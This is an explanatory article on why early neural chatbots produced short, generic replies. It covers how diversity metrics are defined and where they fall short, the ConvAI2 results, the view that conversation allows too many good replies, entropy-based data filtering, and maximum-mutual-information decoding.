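# Why chatbots give short, generic replies, and whether emotion conditioning or vocabulary changes help

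## What a generic reply is and how it is measured

A generic reply is one that would fit almost any message, such as "I don't know" or "I'm OK". Researchers also call these replies safe, dull or universal. Chatbots trained to predict the next turn in recorded dialogue have given them much more often than people do, and their replies have also tended to be shorter. Researchers began to treat this as a problem around 2015, with the first neural chatbots. They disagree about the cause and have tried many remedies, including giving the model an emotion to express and changing the list of words it can use.

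Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) gave an early example of generic replies in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They trained a model on 20 million message-and-reply pairs from film subtitles and scored its replies by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each word, so a score nearer zero means a more probable reply. When asked "What is your name?", the model ranked "I don't know." highest, at −0.91, followed closely by "I don't know!", "I don't know, sir." and "Oh, my god!". "My name is Robert." scored −1.55. If the logarithms are natural, these scores correspond to average probabilities of about 0.40 and 0.21 per word. The pattern was the same for "How old are you?", where "I don't know." scored −0.79 and "Twenty-five." scored −1.64. Li and colleagues picked the lower-ranked examples by hand, so the lists show that the model could produce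 sensible answers, but not how many it produced.

The stock phrases were common in the training data, but far more common in the model's output. About 0.45% of the subtitle sentences contained "I don't know". When the model replied to test messages, four strings made up 32% of everything it wrote: "Oh my god", "I don't think that is a good idea", "I don't know" and "I don't know what you are talking about". The first percentage covers one phrase and the second covers four, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

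### How these models write a reply

The chatbots of that period were mostly sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that take one text as input and generate another. Researchers adapted the design from machine translation by using messages and replies in place of sentences and their translations. The dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that an encoder condenses the message into a list of numbers, and a decoder starts from that list and generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

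The decoder can write only tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, limited theirs to the 16,384 most frequent words in the data. At each step the decoder gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability, which depends on the message and on the tokens already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply:

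p(reply | message) = p(token 1 | message) × p(token 2 | message, token 1) × …

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network to make the replies in the data as probable as possible. The reply a person actually gave to a message is called the reference reply. Training minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the reference reply. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

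Every reply in the training data ends with an end-of-sentence token, a marker that the model learns to predict just as it predicts words. The reply stops when the model generates this marker. No separate part of the network sets the length, so a reply is short when the model generates the marker early.

Decoding is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into a reply. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial replies at each step and returns the one with the highest total probability. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Serban, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) describes sampling as a way to get entirely new replies and beam search as a way to find highly probable ones. Li and colleagues used a beam search that kept 200 partial replies,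 so the ranking in their example closely follows the model's probabilities, and "I don't know" came first because the model gave it the highest probability.

### Short, common and unrelated

Papers on generic replies often do not distinguish between replies that are short, replies that consist of common words, and replies that have no particular connection to the message. These properties often occur together, as in "I don't know", but a reply can have any one of them without the others.

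A generic reply fits many different messages, whatever its length or vocabulary. "Twenty-five" is one word long, but it answers "How old are you?" well. "My name is Robert" contains only everyday words, yet it would make no sense after most messages. A model that Li and colleagues trained on Twitter conversations gave the same eight-word reply, "I have no idea what you're talking about," to a message about biscuits and to one about a song at a wedding.

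Longer replies were also less varied in a larger test. Csaky and colleagues trained a model on 220,000 Twitter exchanges, and its replies averaged 20.6 words against 14.0 for the people in the data. The people's replies contained about 39 times as many different words for each word written, so the model's lack of variety was not due to short replies.

A single "I don't know" is a normal reply. It becomes a problem when a chatbot gives the same answer to message after message, so *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018) treats the fault as a property of the model's output as a whole and calls it the low-diversity problem. Most automatic measures also assess whole sets of replies. They pool the words from a few thousand replies and compute one number, usually without using the messages they answer.

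### The automatic measures

Length is the simplest measure. Researchers usually report the average number of words per reply, which can be compared with the average for the reference replies. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, trained a chatbot on film dialogue and found that its replies averaged 11.7 words, about 81% of the reference average of 14.4. Averages can mislead because some early models repeated a phrase until they hit the length limit. Wei and colleagues allowed for this by counting at most four repeats of the same word. *A Dual Encoder Sequence to Sequence Model for Open-Domain Dialogue Modeling* (2017) reports one baseline system with an average length of almost 50 words, which was the maximum. By median length, which a few very long replies cannot distort, the same system was level with another model in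 the comparison.

Word rarity measures how unusual the words in a reply are. It is the negative logarithm of each word's share of the training data, averaged over all the words in the replies. With base-2 logarithms, a word that makes up 1 in 100 training words scores 6.6, and one that makes up 1 in 10,000 scores 13.3. Csaky and colleagues computed this for DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations written for English learners. The human replies scored 8.39 and their baseline model's replies scored 7.30. This gap of about one point means the model's typical word was roughly twice as common as a person's.

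Entropy is calculated from the replies alone and measures how evenly they spread over different words. It is the sum of −p log p over each different word, where p is the word's share of the generated text. A model that writes only "I don't know" uses three words equally often and has an entropy of 1.58 in base 2, however many replies it gives. In the film-dialogue experiment of Wei and colleagues, entropy was 8.91 for people and 7.92 for the chatbot.

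Researchers confuse these two measures. Wei and colleagues admit in a footnote that an earlier paper from their group had reported word rarity as "entropy", and Csaky and colleagues call the rarity formula "word entropy". A reader who compares "entropy" figures across papers has to check which formula each paper used.

Li and colleagues proposed two measures that became standard, distinct-1 and distinct-2. Distinct-1 is the number of different words generated divided by the total number of words generated, and distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the same total. Suppose a chatbot answers four messages, three times with "I don't know" and once with "My name is Robert". The replies contain 13 words in total, 7 different words and 5 different pairs (two from "I don't know" and three from "My name is Robert"). Distinct-1 is 7/13, or 0.54, and distinct-2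 is 5/13, or 0.38.

This definition varies between papers. *Self-Attention-Based Message-Relevant Response Generation for Neural Conversation Model* (2018) divides the number of different pairs by the total number of pairs. The four replies contain nine pairs, so the same text would get a distinct-2 of 5/9, or 0.56.

None of these numbers depends on whether a reply suits its message. Csaky and colleagues showed this by scoring random human replies from the DailyDialog training data as if they were answers to the test messages. The random replies matched the real ones on word rarity (8.40 against 8.39) and scored higher on distinct-1 (0.058 against 0.049). Rarity and variety can also change separately. *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation* (2022) found that two earlier training methods had made replies more varied but had only reduced the use of the most frequent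 words, without adding more low-frequency ones.

A different kind of measure, Relative Utterance Quantity, counts how often the model scores the reference reply above "I don't know".

### Why distinct scores fall as text grows

Suppose the chatbot in the worked example receives four more messages and gives the same four replies again. It has now written 26 words, but still only 7 different ones. Distinct-1 therefore halves from 0.54 to 0.27, and distinct-2 from 0.38 to 0.19, even though the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed.

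Distinct scores also fall as human-written text gets longer. Each new word adds one to the total, but it adds to the count of different words only if it has not appeared before, which happens less often as the text grows. Linguists knew this long before chatbots, because distinct-1 is the same calculation as their type-token ratio. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, trace the problem to studies of children's speech, in which a child's ratio fell simply because the child talked more. Csaky and colleagues also found the decline in human dialogue and concluded that distinct scores are comparable only when they come from the same test data.

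Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words so as not to favour long replies. The division overcorrects. Liu and colleagues generated sets of 2,000 sentences from a fixed distribution of words, changing only the sentence length, and distinct-1 fell sharply as the sentences grew longer. A system can thus raise its score by writing less, which is awkward for a measure that researchers use to study replies that are too short. Four replies reading "Ok", "Yes", "No" and "Sure" have a distinct-1 of 1.0, the highest possible. (Their distinct-2 is zero, since one-word replies contain no pairs, and this is one reason to report both.)

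For the same reason, the scores in the literature mean little on their own. The model behind the "What is your name?" example had a distinct-1 of 0.0056, or about one different word for every 180 it wrote, while the Twitter model of Li and colleagues scored 0.023. Either score is useful for comparison with another system's score on the same messages. Comparing it with a score from another paper could mislead in either direction, because the number of test messages and the average reply length would differ.

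Researchers have tried two ways to stop text length from skewing distinct scores. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) reports the scores only for text samples of a fixed size. Liu and colleagues instead divided the number of different words by the number expected if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely, rather than by the total number of words. For a vocabulary of V words and a text of C words, that expected number is V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]. It levels off as the text gets longer, as the actual number of different words does. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the size they used in their simulations, it is about 984 for a text of 1,000 words and about 29,400 for a text of 100,000.

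The corrected score agreed somewhat better with human judgement. Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the diversity of groups of 15 replies from ten dialogue systems. The correction raised the rank correlation between the automatic score and the human ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on DailyDialog, and from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. Ten systems is a small sample, and the second gain is tiny. The correction also assumes that all words are equally likely, which is false of every language, and Liu and colleagues report that the corrected score still declined for longer texts on Twitter data.

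### Human ratings

Human rating is the only common method that takes the message into account. The most influential scheme comes from *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Google's Meena chatbot. Raters judge whether each reply makes sense in context and, if it does, whether it is specific to that context. If one speaker says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but is not specific, because it would fit dozens of conversations. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is both sensible and specific.

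To show why it is not enough to ask only whether a reply makes sense, Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot of the time. On specificity, the program scored 0% and DialoGPT 39%. People scored 97% for sense and averaged 86% across the two measures, so their specificity was about 75%. By this test, roughly a quarter of what people say in casual chat is generic, so a chatbot that never gave generic replies would not talk like a person.

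Specificity is also the harder quality to judge. Raters agreed with one another on 66% of specificity labels, compared with 76% for sensibleness.

Raters' preferences depend on what they are asked. Li and colleagues instructed judges to prefer the more specific reply in head-to-head comparisons, so those results are weak evidence of which chatbot people would rather talk to. *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) describes an experiment that adjusted several features of a chatbot separately and collected broader ratings. Less repetition improved every rating, and more specific replies made the chatbot seem more interesting and a better listener, but making replies more closely related to the user's last message brought no gain. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) reports that human judgements of a reply's quality are roughly independent of its length.

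### Bots against people in the ConvAI2 logs

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a public competition held in 2018, in which 23 teams entered chatbots that had to get to know a stranger in a short chat, each playing a character from a few lines of description. The organisers first ranked the entries with automatic scores, including F1, which measured how many words a reply shared with the reference reply. Always answering "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6, just above the best entry at 19.5. That answer is only a string of frequent words, so its high score is a reason for caution about scoring replies by word overlap.

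Six teams advanced to a round in which paid crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each bot and rated from 1 to 4 how much they enjoyed talking to it. Dinan and colleagues then counted words in the logs of these conversations and of conversations between people. In the table, "rare words" is the rate of words that appeared fewer than 100 times in the training data, and "repeated pairs" is the rate at which a speaker reused the same two-word sequence.

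| Speaker | Enjoyment (1–4) | Words per reply | Rare words | Repeated pairs | Unique replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.46 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 2.47 | 99% |
| Lost in Conversation | 3.11 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 2.67 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 5.04 | 97% |
| Little Baby | 2.4 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 2.69 | 91% |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 2.36 | 9.5 | 1.3 | 11.34 | 83% |
| Happy Minions | 1.92 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 6.56 | 53% |
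| ADAPT Centre | 1.59 | 15.1 | 1.7 | 11.53 | 98% |

Five of the six bots wrote shorter replies than people did, five used rare words at most about half as often, and all six repeated themselves more. Happy Minions differed most from people. Its replies were the shortest and plainest, and only 53% of them were unique in the logs.

ADAPT Centre's bot wrote longer replies than people and rarely repeated one, but crowdworkers liked it least. It used few rare words and kept reusing the same short sequences of words. Little Baby came close to people on rare words and repetition, as expected of a bot that selects ready-made replies instead of composing its own, but it still rated well below the winner, Lost in Conversation. The winner wrote shorter and less varied replies than Hugging Face's bot. Dinan and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face's bot rated lower because it asked too many questions.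 It opened a reply with a question word 107 times in its 100 conversations, compared with 12 times for people.

The length column needs some caution because, as Dinan and colleagues note, speakers may copy the length of their partner's messages. People wrote between 10.2 and 11.9 words per turn when talking to the bots, compared with 13.7 when talking to each other. The conversations also lasted only four to six turns, so raters had little chance to tire of a bot that repeated its answers.

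Large language models have since replaced all of these systems, and their replies are usually long, which creates the opposite measurement problem. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) points out that on open-ended tasks such as story writing, a newer diversity score called DSI can favour a text just because it is longer. It therefore ranks each text only against others of the same length.

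## The view that conversation allows too many good replies

Many researchers trace generic replies to a difference between conversation and translation, the task for which sequence-to-sequence models were designed. A sentence has few correct translations, all with the same meaning, while a message has many good replies that can mean quite different things. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, illustrate this with the message "I would add Metropolis to the list", which is about a film. Their two French translations differ only slightly in wording, but their six replies include praise for the film, a remark about its director and a question about whether it was based on a book.

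Mou, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence to Backward and Forward Sequences*, suggested early on that a message may not carry enough information to determine its reply. They also saw how much people's replies vary when they asked two volunteers to answer about 50 messages from a Chinese web forum. One volunteer's answers shared no two-word sequence with the replies originally posted.

Having many good replies to a message could lead a chatbot to give generic ones. Suppose 100 people answer "What did you do today?" Four of them say "Not much", and the other 96 each say something different. A model that has learned these answers perfectly gives "Not much" a probability of 0.04 and every other answer 0.01. The stock phrase is the most probable reply, although 96% of people gave a specific one. More data or a larger network would not change this ranking, because the model's probabilities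 already match the answers people gave. Stock phrases and common words rank high because many speakers use them, while the probability of specific replies is divided among many different ones.

The variety of good replies is another reason for caution about word-overlap scores. According to *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019), comparing a chatbot's reply with a single reference reply penalises good replies that differ from it.

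### Shuffling translation pairs

Wei and colleagues tested the view by making translation more like conversation. They compared their film-dialogue chatbot, trained on 221,000 samples, with the same kind of model trained on 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences. Both used beam search with 12 partial outputs. The chatbot's replies were about a fifth shorter than people's, while the translations were 98.9% as long as the reference translations.

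Wei and colleagues then randomly shuffled the German sentences among a share of the translation pairs, in separate runs with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pairs. An English sentence about fishing quotas might now be paired with a German one about football. This makes an English sentence appear to allow many unrelated translations, while the languages and the network stay the same. The table shows the results together with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the word sequences in a system's output match those in a human reference.

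| Output | Length (% of reference) | Word rarity | Entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue, people | 100 | 8.79 | 8.91 | – |
| Film dialogue, model | 81.3 | 8.08 | 7.92 | 1.84 |
| Translation, people | 100 | 11.4 | 10.2 | – |
| Translation, model, no shuffling | 98.9 | 11.1 | 9.98 | 27.2 |
| 25% shuffled | 97.9 | 10.9 | 9.81 | 24.4 |
| 50% shuffled | 96.6 | 10.8 | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| 75% shuffled | 92.6 | 10.6 | 9.39 | 17.2 |
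| 100% shuffled | 74.0 | 9.34 | 4.46 | 0.02 |

Every measure fell at every step, as expected if the view is right, but the effect on length was small. Shuffling half the data shortened the translations by about 2 percentage points, and even at 75% they were much closer to human length than the chatbot's replies were. Word choice changed sooner. With 75% of pairs shuffled, the translations scored 0.8 below people on word rarity, slightly further than the chatbot, which scored 0.71 below, though 0.3 of the translations' gap existed before any shuffling.

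The small effect of partial shuffling makes sense. When 75% of the pairs are wrong, an English sentence still has a one-in-four chance of appearing with its real translation, and the remaining probability is spread over millions of unrelated sentences, so the real translation is still by far the most likely. With total shuffling, the English sentence carries no information about the German one, and the best a model can do is ignore it. Real conversation falls between these two conditions, because a message has many possible replies that are all related to it.

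Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, also found that a translation model tolerates mismatched pairs well. When they kept all their correct German–English pairs and added an equal number of shuffled ones, BLEU fell only from 27.2 to 25.3. Wei and colleagues shuffled half of their data, which halved the number of correct pairs, and lost 6.1 points. The systems differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that some of this larger drop came from losing correct pairs. Khayrallah and Koehn did not measure length.

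The comparison between the chatbot and the unshuffled translator also has weaknesses. The translator had 26 times as much training data, and Wei and colleagues did not train a translator on a set as small as the film dialogue. They describe the two models as identical, but their appendix lists small differences: the chatbot had a vocabulary of 50,000 words and the translator 30,000 per language, and the networks had 1,000 and 1,024 units, respectively. Film dialogue and news also differ in style.

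One further result does not fit this view. Earlier research found that a translation network's internal state keeps track of how many words it has processed, which may help it stop at the right length. Wei and colleagues measured how well a simple linear formula could recover the current position from that state, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the decoder, the translator scored 0.87 and the chatbot 0.17. Shuffling half of the pairs lowered the translator's score to 0.62, closer to the chatbot's. But with all pairs shuffled, the score rose back to 0.85, even though this model wrote the shortest output. Wei and colleagues say they have no good explanation. They conclude only that the number of plausible replies "could be one cause" of short and meaningless ones.

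### Hiding part of the source sentence

Five years later, Riley and Chiang (2022) ran a better-controlled experiment in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, increasing the number of valid outputs without giving the model any wrong pairs. They used about 206,000 German–English and 231,000 Chinese–English sentence pairs from TED talks, each set about as large as the film dialogue. They cut every source sentence to its first 90%, 80% and so on down to nothing, and left the English translation whole. A model given only the first few words of a German sentence must still produce a complete English one, so any plausible completion is valid. They trained models on each version with the same network and settings.

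The model's outputs became more generic as it was given less of the source sentence. One test sentence introduces a design contest by a speaker named Peter Skillman. Given the whole sentence, the model named Skillman and the contest, though it garbled the contest's title. Given 30% of it, the model wrote "I'm going to tell you a little bit about this" after the opening words. Given none of it, the model wrote "And I said, 'Well, I'm going to show you a little bit.'" This last output is the TED-talk counterpart of "I don't know", and the model produced it simply because so many different sentences were possible.

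As Riley and Chiang removed more of the source, wider beam searches produced outputs much shorter than the reference translations, while greedy decoding produced much longer ones because the model got stuck in loops. Having many valid outputs therefore does not make text short by itself.

Riley and Chiang also tested whether the spread of probability was enough to explain these faults. They retrained the models with label smoothing, which teaches a model to reserve a little probability for every word in the vocabulary. Like cutting the source, this spread the probability over more outputs, but it barely changed repetition or the length of beam search outputs. Something else about the less constrained task must matter, but they did not identify it.

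*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) qualifies the claim that a sentence has few correct translations. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar measured how much people's answers to the same input differ by counting the edits needed to turn one answer into another and dividing by the average length. Translations varied much more than corrections of grammatical errors, a task with few acceptable answers. The grammar model gave 40% of its probability, on average, to one output, and the quality of its corrections held steady however widely it searched. The translation models spread their probability over many outputs, and their translations got worse once the search kept more than about four partial translations at a time, because the models favoured outputs that were too short.

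Translation therefore has a mild form of the problem. Conversation differs because its valid outputs vary in meaning as well as in wording. Stahlberg and colleagues did not test a chatbot, but if grammar correction, translation and conversation lie on one scale, with conversation at the far end, the view implies that chatbots would give generic replies.

### Choosing the words and ordering them

Wu and colleagues tried to derive the same conclusion mathematically. They begin by splitting the probability of a reply into two factors:

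p(reply | message) = p(word set | message) × p(reply | word set, message)

The first factor is the probability of choosing the reply's words. The second is the probability of arranging those words in the reply's order. The split is exact because every reply has only one set of words.

For the first factor, Wu and colleagues consider a message with K good replies, each with a different set of words. They argue that the probability of each set is at most about 1/K. They treat the words of a reply as independent, assume that all replies have the same length, and apply Jensen's inequality, by which the average of several numbers' logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of their average. They then use Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, to argue that a typical word appears about once among the K replies.

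Only the Jensen's inequality step of this argument is a proof. The rest is approximate, because words in real sentences are far from independent ("know" is much more likely after "I don't") and replies vary in length. The upper limit on the average probability still holds, because the probabilities of K different word sets cannot add up to more than 1, so their average cannot exceed 1/K. The six replies to the *Metropolis* message can therefore average at most about 0.17, while a model could in principle give a probability of 1 to the only correct translation of a sentence.

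The next step, working out which words benefit, relies more on the assumption that words are independent. Under that assumption, a model does best by giving each word a probability proportional to how often it occurs across the replies. In the *Metropolis* replies, "film", "is" and "a" occur three times each, and "director" and "background" once each. The model therefore favors common words, but it also favors "film", which is specific to the message. Word counts among the replies to one message therefore do not fully explain why a chatbot would say "I don't know" instead of "I love this film".

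That explanation has to come from the second factor, and here Wu and colleagues need a definition. They call a reply universal if it meets two conditions:

- It consists only of words among the t most frequent, where t is more than 1,000. By Zipf's law, the 1,000th most frequent word makes up about 1 in 10,000 words of text.
- The number of messages it answers, M, grows in proportion to the size of the data. Other replies occur only a small, fixed number of times.

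Under this definition, doubling the data doubles the number of times "I don't know" occurs, but a particular remark about a film director stays rare.

Wu and colleagues then apply Bayes' rule to the ordering factor:

p(reply | word set, message) = p(reply | word set) × p(message | reply) / p(message | word set)

The first term on the right does not involve the message. It measures only how natural the sentence is, given its words. The message can affect the ordering only through the fraction, and the rest of the argument estimates that fraction in three steps:

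1. A universal reply answers M messages, so the probability of any one message given that reply is 1/M, which is close to zero in a large dataset.
2. For a given set of words, universal replies take up almost all the probability, because each occurs so often.
3. A specific reply follows K different messages, so the probability of each message given that reply is 1/K.

Putting these together gives, for a specific reply,

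p(reply | word set, message) ≈ p(reply | word set) / (p(reply | word set) + Kε)

where ε is a very small number. The content of the message has dropped out, and only the number of replies it allows remains. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on the ordering step mostly teaches the model to write grammatical sentences from common words, whatever the message was.

The near-zero probability in step 1 follows directly from the definition. Step 2 uses Zipf's law and a rough estimate of how many word combinations are universal, but its conclusion comes mainly from the definition, which lets M grow without limit. Step 3 assumes that a reply has as many possible predecessors as successors. Wu and colleagues reason that this should hold because each reply is also the message for the next turn. The derivation of the final formula also replaces equalities with looser proportionalities. It is best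 read as a sketch of how stock phrases could crowd out specific replies, since it assumes from the start that stock phrases are overwhelmingly common.

A further difficulty is that most messages in two real datasets have only one reply. Wu and colleagues used six million training pairs from Douban, a Chinese social network, where 70% of the messages had exactly one reply and another 24% had two. In DailyDialog, Csaky and colleagues found that 60,000 of 72,000 different messages occurred with only one reply. Taken literally, K is 1 for most of this training data, so the ceiling of 1/K sets no limit. The argument can still hold if K counts the replies to all similar messages, since a network that has seen ten versions of "How was your weekend?" will treat them much alike. But none of these experiments measured K in that sense.

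Wu and colleagues also tested a remedy. For each training pair, they drew random replies from the data, most of which do not fit the message, and penalised the model unless it scored the real reply higher by a set margin. Three annotators judged ten replies to each of 100 messages. The share rated relevant and informative rose from 27.0% to 36.4%, and the share rated only acceptable, a category that includes generic replies, fell from 20.5% to 15.4%.

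The penalty's success does not confirm the diagnosis, because it would help against any cause that makes stock phrases too probable. The penalised model also predicted the words of human replies in the test data better, with a perplexity (roughly, the number of words it was choosing between at each step) of 85.6, compared with 110.0 for the ordinary model. This counts against the diagnosis, because if the ordinary model had already learned the true spread of replies, the penalty could not have improved its predictions that much.

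### Removing the ambiguous pairs

If messages with many replies confuse a model, removing them from the training data should help. Csaky and colleagues built a filter for this purpose that needs no human labels. For each message in the data, they computed the entropy of its replies:

H(message) = −Σ p(reply | message) × log₂ p(reply | message)

The sum runs over the different replies that follow the message. A message that always gets the same reply scores 0, and one with four equally common replies scores 2. In DailyDialog, "yes." occurred 173 times as a message and scored 7.06. "thank you." and "why?" scored almost as high.

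They scored replies the same way, by how many different messages each one follows. This gave them three filters, which removed high-scoring messages, high-scoring replies, or both. On DailyDialog, removing every pair that scored above 1 cut the data by 5.6%, 7.0% and 12.2%, respectively. They also tried grouping similar sentences before scoring, so that "How are you?" and "Hi Mary, how are you?" would count together, but this worked less well.

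| DailyDialog training data | Words per reply | Word rarity | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 8.6 | 7.30 | 0.0290 |
| Ambiguous messages removed | 9.4 | 7.19 | 0.0262 |
| Ambiguous replies removed | 10.9 | 7.67 | 0.0266 |
| Both removed | 9.8 | 7.44 | 0.0247 |
| People | 14.1 | 8.39 | 0.0488 |

Filtering made replies longer, and removing ambiguous replies gave the largest gain. This fits poorly with the view that messages allow too many replies, which predicts that removing messages with many replies should help most. Removing those messages lengthened the model's replies by less than one word and made their vocabulary more common. Removing ambiguous replies took stock phrases out of the replies that the model learned to imitate. No filter improved distinct-1, though longer replies lower that score by themselves.

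The amount of training mattered at least as much as the filter. On the unfiltered data, the model's replies averaged 8.6 words at the usual stopping point and 11.5 after 150 passes, a bigger gain than any filter had produced with the usual amount of training. Csaky and colleagues warn that a model trained for so long has partly memorised its data, and the test set shares many messages with the training set. Even so, replies grew longer with more training on the same ambiguous data.

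Results on other data were mixed. On film dialogue, removing ambiguous replies raised the average length from 8.1 to 12.0 words, close to the human average of 13.1, but the replies used slightly more common words. On Twitter, where the baseline's replies were already longer than people's, the same filter raised the average from 20.6 to 29.0 words and lowered both word rarity and distinct-1. Csaky and colleagues ran no human evaluation, and other researchers have since retested the method.

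Extra information can narrow the range of plausible replies without discarding any data, and Wei and colleagues suggest that this is why a keyword or more of the earlier conversation helps a chatbot. Mou and colleagues had earlier built a system that picked a noun with a strong statistical link to the message and then wrote a reply around it. Its replies were more specific, with word rarity (measured on Chinese characters) rising from 6.96 to 9.14, compared with 8.83 for people's replies. Volunteers preferred the keyword system in 49% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 25%. The replies did not get longer, however. They averaged 5.31 characters with a keyword and 5.61 without, compared with 9.19 for people.

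### Why many good replies are not enough

The main objection to this view is that it explains only why each specific reply is improbable. If it sampled its replies, the perfect model in the invented example would say "Not much" 4% of the time, as often as people do. Its replies would become generic only if it always picked the most probable one.

Experiments on translation support the objection. Riley and Chiang searched for probable outputs and also drew 1,000 random ones for each test sentence. The random outputs were close to human translations in length at every setting, even when the model was given almost none of the source sentence, and they repeated words about as often as people did. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found much the same for models that translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. Random outputs roughly matched human translations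 in length and in their use of words and word pairs. Beam search outputs differed from human translations in both respects and were usually shorter.

Both experiments concern translation, so they show what can happen in a chatbot but don't prove that it does. Riley and Chiang also found that grammatical errors were very common in their randomly drawn outputs.

The objection narrows what the view can explain. Having many good replies makes the most probable one a poor choice, as the contrast between grammar correction and translation suggests, but it cannot explain why a model would give "I don't know" a higher probability than the rate at which people say it.

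*An Equal-Size Hard EM Algorithm for Diverse Dialogue Generation* (2022) argues that large language models give fewer generic replies because they have the capacity to learn that one message can have many replies. Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, tested how much of that variety chat models produce. They drew five replies to the same message from Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, and asked people to count how many had different meanings. The average was 2.67. When they had the model write five replies one after another, telling it to make each different from the earlier ones, the average rose to 4.66. The replies fitted the conversation equally well in both cases.

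The smaller models tested showed the same gap. Part of it arose because the sampling somewhat favoured more probable words, and current models are far more capable. But the range of good replies was clearly available to these models, and ordinary sampling reached only about half of it. Their probability was too concentrated, whereas the argument from many good replies assumes a model that spreads its probability as widely as people do.

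## The view that the most probable reply is the wrong one to pick

Generic replies can also come from the decoding step. On this view, even a model that has learned exactly how people talk will sound dull if it always gives its most probable reply.

Suppose people answer a certain message with "I don't know" two times in ten and with each of eight specific replies one time in ten. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly but always returns the most probable reply will return "I don't know" every time. If it samples from the probabilities instead, it will return "I don't know" two times in ten, as people do.

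The problem gets worse as the number of good replies grows. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, calculated how rare a bad output can be in the training data and still become the most probable one. With 20 equally good outputs and ten bad ones, a good output is the most probable as long as the bad ones make up less than a third of the data. In their other case there are 2^100 good outputs, which stands for all the abstracts someone could write for one scientific paper. A bad output is then the most probable unless the bad ones make up less than about 8 parts in 10^30. A perfectly trained model could therefore rank an output first that would turn up only once in a trillion samples. "I don't know" is not bad data, but it can become the most probable reply in the same way, because it is always the same string while the specific replies all differ.

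### Maximum mutual information

Li and colleagues accepted that the most probable reply was the wrong target but did not want to sample. They thought it better to find a proper objective than to "cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it". The objective they chose was maximum mutual information (MMI), which speech recognition researchers had used since the 1980s. It measures how much more often a message and a reply occur together than they would by chance:

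log [ p(message, reply) / (p(message) × p(reply)) ]

The probability of the pair is p(message) × p(reply | message), so p(message) cancels and leaves

log p(reply | message) − log p(reply)

The second term is the probability of the reply after any message at all. A language model, a network that predicts text without seeing the message, can estimate it. Li and colleagues multiplied this term by a weight, λ, which sets the strength of the penalty:

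score = log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

With λ at 0, this is ordinary decoding. Suppose that "I don't know" makes up 5% of all replies and that one of the specific replies in the example makes up 0.01%. With the full penalty (λ = 1), the score depends on the ratio of a reply's probability after this message to its probability overall. "I don't know" is 4 times as likely after this message as it is overall (0.2 against 0.05), and the specific reply is 1,000 times as likely (0.1 against 0.0001). A weak penalty is enough here, since the specific reply scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.11.

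Too strong a penalty favors odd replies that people would hardly ever say. Such a reply might have a probability of 0.001 after this message and one in ten million in general. Its ratio is 10,000, so at full strength it ranks above all the others. At λ = 0.5 the specific reply ranks first again.

Li and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. A language model gives a high probability to any fluent sentence, so subtracting its score penalises fluency as well as stock phrases. In theory this does no harm while λ is below 1, because an ungrammatical reply should have a very low probability with or without the message, and subtracting only part of the language model's log-probability still leaves a very low score. In practice, the chatbot sometimes gave an ungrammatical reply too high a probability after a message, and the reply then ranked first once the penalty was applied.

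They fixed this by penalising only the first few words of each reply. The ungrammatical stretches had mostly appeared late in long replies. The opening words largely determine the rest, so penalising the opening is enough to steer a reply away from "I don't know". A penalty that faded gradually worked no better than a sharp cutoff. They also added a reward for each word, and tuned its weight and λ for the best BLEU score on a separate set of conversations.

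The other form of MMI comes from Bayes' theorem, which allows log p(reply) to be replaced by log p(reply | message) + log p(message) − log p(message | reply). The term log p(message) is the same for every candidate reply, so it can be dropped, leaving

score = (1 − λ) log p(reply | message) + λ log p(message | reply)

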